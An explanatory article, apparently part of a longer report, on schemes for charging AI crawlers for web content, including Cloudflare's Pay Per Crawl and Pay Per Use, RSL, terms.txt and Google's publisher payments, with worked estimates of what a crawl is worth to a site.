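Plagiarism Today's *Cloudflare Launches Tool to Monetize AI Crawlers* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether any AI company had signed up for Pay Per Crawl when it launched. But on the day of the launch, Matthew Prince wrote in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) that "a majority of the world's leading publishers and AI companies" had joined Cloudflare in changing the default to block crawlers that don't pay.

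Sixteen months later the service was still in closed beta. Owners can now set different prices for different content. Cloudflare doesn't publish the share it keeps or the names of the paying crawlers, so outsiders can't estimate what sites have earned.

Anthropic's search crawler fetched 420,680 pages from PatronView, the donor database described earlier, in one week of June 2026. At the minimum price, those pages would have cost Anthropic $421, or about $1,800 a month at that rate. The site normally costs $90 a month to run. But Anthropic would probably fetch far fewer pages if it had to pay for them, and it might fetch none.

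### From crawls to uses

Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that it would start turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it.

When AI services share copies of a page between users, a charge per fetch earns the publisher less than the same charge per answer. In the earlier example of a page that answered 1,440 questions from 48 fetches, a charge of $0.001 per fetch would bring the publisher about 5 cents, while the same charge per answer would bring $1.44.

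Cloudflare began with two small AI search companies, which pay in different ways:

- Ceramic.ai pays publishers who opt in when their content appears in its search results. It also shows them which queries led to their pages, which snippet appeared and how high the page ranked on average.
- You.com lets an AI agent buy a particular piece of premium content when it needs it, with no commitment beforehand.

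PPC Land notes that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either arrangement. Conroy describes the whole effort as an experiment.

Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September 2026. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026). These payments are harder for publishers to check than Pay Per Crawl charges, each of which matches a request in the site's own log. The AI company that owes the money also counts the uses, and a publisher can't see the answers the company gives to other people.

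The new model also removes the incentive that a price per fetch gives a crawler's operator to stop fetching pages that haven't changed. If the operator pays only for pages it uses, unnecessary fetches are free again, although they still add to the load on the site's server.

Cloudflare has a third product, the Monetization Gateway, for sites that want to charge agents. It can put a price on any web page, dataset or software interface (API) behind Cloudflare (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, through an open protocol called x402. The gateway was in closed beta by 1 October (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). Its first named sellers include Ceramic.ai, the investors' network Stocktwits and one of Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare lists their products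 as model tokens, APIs and tools for agents, so these early sales are weak evidence about demand for articles. Amazon's cloud division offers a similar charge per request on its own CDN.

### Tolls and licence files outside Cloudflare

Publishers that use TollBit's paywall send the AI bots they recognise to a TollBit address, where each bot's operator can buy access at a price the publisher has set. This is similar to Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, but sites don't have to be Cloudflare customers to use it. TollBit's published statistics on bot traffic and bots ignoring bans show that AI companies want the pages, but not how much anyone has paid for them.

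Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies backed in September 2025, lets a site set licence terms for AI crawlers. The site adds a line to robots.txt pointing to a second file with the terms, which can require a payment for each crawl or each answer that uses the site's content, a subscription, or only a credit to the source. Like robots.txt, the licence file doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it, so a site needs a CDN or its own software to block unlicensed crawlers. No AI company had agreed to pay under RSL when it launched.

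RSL's founders also set up a collective to negotiate for many publishers at once, much as music rights societies do for songwriters. At least one company has since bought this kind of collective license. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo signed up in November 2026 with the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search.

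Chowdhury proposes a file called terms.txt, which can set a different price for each purpose. A recipe site might write:

```
Path: /recipes/
Purpose: search      allow
Purpose: archive     allow
Purpose: train-ai    charge 0.002 USD/request
```

The site's own server enforces these terms. A crawler signs a request that states its purpose, and the server checks the signature, looks up the price and verifies the payment. It then delivers the page with a signed receipt, which both sides can use to settle disputes over what was delivered.

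In Chowdhury's tests, a paid request took 0.65 milliseconds longer than an ordinary one. Over five million requests, that adds about an hour of processor time, compared with the 417 hours that the hypothetical site above needed to build the pages. The tests ran on a single machine with simulated clients, so they show that the checks take little processor time but not whether any AI company would pay. A company could also declare "search" and then train a model on the page, because, as Chowdhury concedes, a signature proves who stated a purpose but not that the statement is true.

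Prince also suggested that sites might charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting, according to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). A discount would encourage agents to state a purpose, but it would also give them a reason to claim whichever purpose gets the lowest price.

### Licences and other payments

Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. IT Brief New Zealand gives the same number for the past year alone, but this is probably a misreading, because several of the best-known agreements date from 2023 and 2024.

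The largest direct licensing contract with a reported value is OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years. The publisher keeps the whole fee under a direct contract. But an AI company has little reason to negotiate separately with thousands of small sites, and Rijo notes that these contracts go mostly to the largest groups. Weiss and colleagues argue that a market for content has emerged, but they think licences are unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost.

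Google has begun to pay some publishers according to how much their content contributes to its AI search features. About 100 publishers are in the pilot. One received more than $1 million over a year and another roughly $50,000 to $60,000, according to a report by The Information summarised in Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). Some got less than $1,000, and small and midsize sites received payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, according to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, a site that earns $10,000 a month from ads would get less than $10 a month from Google's pilot.

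Google also pays for access that it can't get by crawling. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* counts more than 3,000 publications and other content providers among the company's partners, and describes payments for extended display rights and for delivery through APIs. But Google has refused to pay for training on openly available pages. Digiday reports that the company is willing to pay for archives, private datasets and work that publishers have opted out of AI training. Publishers reject as false the distinction between using their work in training and using it in AI answers.

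Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, also charges for access rather than training. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text for free, so customers pay for fast, reliable delivery in a convenient format. Google became the first big customer in 2022, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have since joined, which shows that AI companies will pay for pages they could scrape if buying them is easier. The service brought in a little over $3 million in the year to June 2023, less than 2% of the Foundation's revenue. That was before the newer agreements, so it probably earns more now.

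### What a crawl is worth to a site

The crawl-to-refer ratio gives a rough way to compare these prices with what sites used to get from search engines. Suppose a site earns $10 from advertising for every 1,000 visits, so that one visit is worth $0.01. The value a crawler brings per page fetched is then:

```
                    value of a visit
value per crawl = ---------------------
                   pages per visitor

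At 5:1        $0.01 / 5     = $0.002
At 1,000:1    $0.01 / 1,000 = $0.00001
```

The next table applies the same calculation to a million fetched pages, using some of Radar's ratios for October 2026.

| Pages per visitor | Visits per million pages | Value of the visits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a typical search engine) | 200,000 | $2,000 |
| 39 (Microsoft) | 25,641 | $256 |
| 484 (Anthropic) | 2,066 | $21 |
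| 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 4,049 (Perplexity) | 247 | $2 |

Serving a million text pages cost the hypothetical site above about $12 in bandwidth and processor time. A search engine that fetched five pages per visitor sent would bring in more than 160 times that amount. The site would break even at about 820 pages per visitor, so Anthropic's crawling would have covered its serving cost in October, but Perplexity's would not. Media files of 5 megabytes cost about $404 per million to serve, which lowers the break-even ratio to 25:1, so even Microsoft's crawling would lose money for the site.

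Pay Per Crawl's minimum price is $1,000 per million pages. This is about 80 times the cost of serving text, so even the lowest price is mostly a payment for the content. It is about what a site would earn from a search engine that sends one visitor for every ten pages it fetches, and half of what the site would earn at one visitor for every five pages.

All of this depends on the assumed $10. A site that sells subscriptions or expensive products may earn far more than a cent per visit, and a volunteer's blog may earn nothing.

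### Lost visits and lost crawls

Lost visits can cost a site much more than bandwidth. The experiment on AI Overviews implies that total clicks from Google to websites fall by about 16%. A site that would otherwise get 100,000 visits a month from Google would lose 16,000 of them, worth $160. Serving a million AI fetches in the same month would cost it $12. But if an engineer has to spend two days a month fending off crawlers, that time costs $1,280, more than either.

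Charging crawlers might not recover the $160, because Google writes its overviews from pages that Googlebot collects, and few sites can risk charging Googlebot. Any payment from OpenAI or Anthropic would be for something other than those overviews.

A crawl doesn't take a reader away from a site, so lost revenue can't be calculated by counting every crawl as a lost visit, or by assuming that an AI company should send as many visits per page fetched as a search engine does. By the second method, a million pages fetched at 1,000 pages per visitor should have brought the site $2,000 but brought $10, a loss of $1,990. If the crawler fetched every page twice, the calculated loss would rise to $3,990, even though nobody had changed what they read. Most AI crawling is for training, and many of those fetches may never affect whether anyone visits the page.

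Prince seems to have made this mistake in 2025, when he wrote that getting traffic was 750 times more difficult with OpenAI than with "the Google of old". In his television interview that May, he had put OpenAI at about 1,500 pages per visitor and the Google of ten years earlier at two, a ratio of 750. But that ratio depends on how much each company crawled as well as how many people it sent. How hard it is for a site to get visitors from OpenAI depends on how many people use ChatGPT, what they ask and how often they click, and none of these changes when GPTBot crawls more.

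The number of crawls can also understate how many visits a site loses, because an AI company can fetch a page once and use it to answer thousands of people, some of whom would otherwise have visited the site. To estimate that loss, a researcher has to compare visits with and without the AI answers, as the studies of AI Overviews did.

### The case for charging

The simplest argument for charging AI companies is that their crawlers impose costs on sites that the companies don't pay. An AI company saves itself effort by fetching everything again each month, and the site pays for the server time. Economists call this an externality, and the standard remedy is to charge whoever causes it.

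Even the minimum price could change a crawler's behaviour. At the hypothetical archive of 100,000 pages, of which 2,000 change each month, a crawler's operator would pay $100 to fetch every page but $2 to fetch only the changed ones. That difference would be a good reason to use sitemaps and conditional requests, which most operators now have little incentive to use. A charge that covered only serving costs would be far too small to have this effect, since a full crawl costs the archive about $1.20.

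The other main argument concerns bargaining power. Cloudflare points out that a site owner who wants a licence needs to know the right person at an AI company and have enough leverage to interest them. A posted price removes the need to negotiate, so the owner of a small site could sell pages on the same terms as a newspaper group. Weiss and colleagues add that restricting access makes a site's content scarcer, and that this has already helped publishers get better deals. They don't compare these publishers with ones that left their pages open, and large publishers might have got good deals anyway.

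A small site's content is still easy to replace after the site posts a price, though. If one of fifty sites with a rye bread recipe starts to charge, an AI company can use the other forty-nine. The owner would probably earn little unless most of the fifty charged too. The main attraction of a collective licence is that it lets many sites charge together.

Prince has suggested paying for originality instead of traffic. He compares an AI model's knowledge to Swiss cheese and says that content should be worth more if it fills one of the holes. Local reporting might do well under such a system, while yet another rye bread recipe would be worth almost nothing. But only the AI company can see where its model's holes are, so publishers would again depend on the buyer's measurements. Weiss and colleagues say that how to value content remains unresolved.

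### Who else would have to pay

Charging for crawling could shut out new search engines, even at a price that barely matters to OpenAI. At $0.001 per page, a start-up crawling a billion pages a month would owe $12 million a year before it had any users. Google would pay nothing, because sites want to stay in its results. If charging became normal, Google's advantage over new competitors would grow.

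Site owners can exempt any crawler from charges, but they are least likely to exempt one they have never heard of. Because it would have few users at first, a new search engine would also fetch many pages per visitor sent, as Bing does.

Archives and researchers face a similar problem, and they usually have no revenue to pay with. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains whose text appears in three large AI training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text in those collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Longpre and colleagues warn that publishers who want to stop commercial training also block archives and academic crawlers, because robots.txt can't distinguish between them.

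Chowdhury sees this as a reason to base prices on a crawler's purpose. Sites are already restricting access, and pricing by purpose would let them give archives and researchers free access while charging AI companies. This would help honest crawlers, provided that site owners write the exemptions. It would also give commercial scrapers a reason to claim they are researchers.

Charging for information also has a more general problem. Once a page exists, letting one more crawler read it costs about a thousandth of a cent ($0.00001). A price that low can't cover the cost of writing the page, but any higher price will turn away some users who value the page at more than it costs to serve. For instance, a university project might get $0.0002 of value from each page, so it would give up if the site charged $0.001.

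In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2024), Yang and Zhang modelled creators who decide how much to produce and AI companies that train on their work. Free use of the data benefited everyone when existing data was abundant, but could hurt creators and consumers when it was scarce, because creators had less reason to make anything new. This suggests that the case for payment is stronger for fresh news than for another copy of widely available facts. The model covers compensation for training in general, so it can't show whether $0.001 per page is too much or too little.

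### Cloudflare as gatekeeper and seller

Cloudflare is involved in almost every step of these sales. It releases the ratios that publishers cite in negotiations, decides which bots count as verified and supplies the tools that block the rest. If an AI company agrees to pay, Cloudflare handles the billing and keeps an undisclosed share. It has also announced wallets that will let AI agents pay for content themselves. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers, according to Weiss and colleagues, so it sells services to both sides.

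In July 2026 Cloudflare also began a pilot that gave OpenAI signals about which pages had changed, PPC Land reported. By November OpenAI was paying Cloudflare for them, according to Prince. The signals could spare sites a great deal of unnecessary crawling, and Cloudflare says it uses only information customers have chosen to share and what it sees of traffic on its network. Still, part of the signals' value comes from sites' own publishing activity, and fewer unnecessary fetches would also reduce what a site could earn by charging per crawl.

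Conroy describes the programme behind these signals as neutral and open to any answer engine "willing to play fair". But Cloudflare decides what counts as fair, and its decisions can affect a fifth of the web at once, as its threatened restrictions on Googlebot showed. Crawler operators that disagree with a decision have few ways to avoid it.

An AI company won't open an account with every small blog, and most bloggers can't verify signatures or chase unpaid bills, so an intermediary has to do much of this work. Chowdhury's prototype shows that a site can enforce its own prices without a CDN, but the site's owner would still need a settlement service to collect the money. TollBit and Amazon already compete with Cloudflare for that business. If Cloudflare published its share of each payment, site owners could at least compare it with its competitors' fees.
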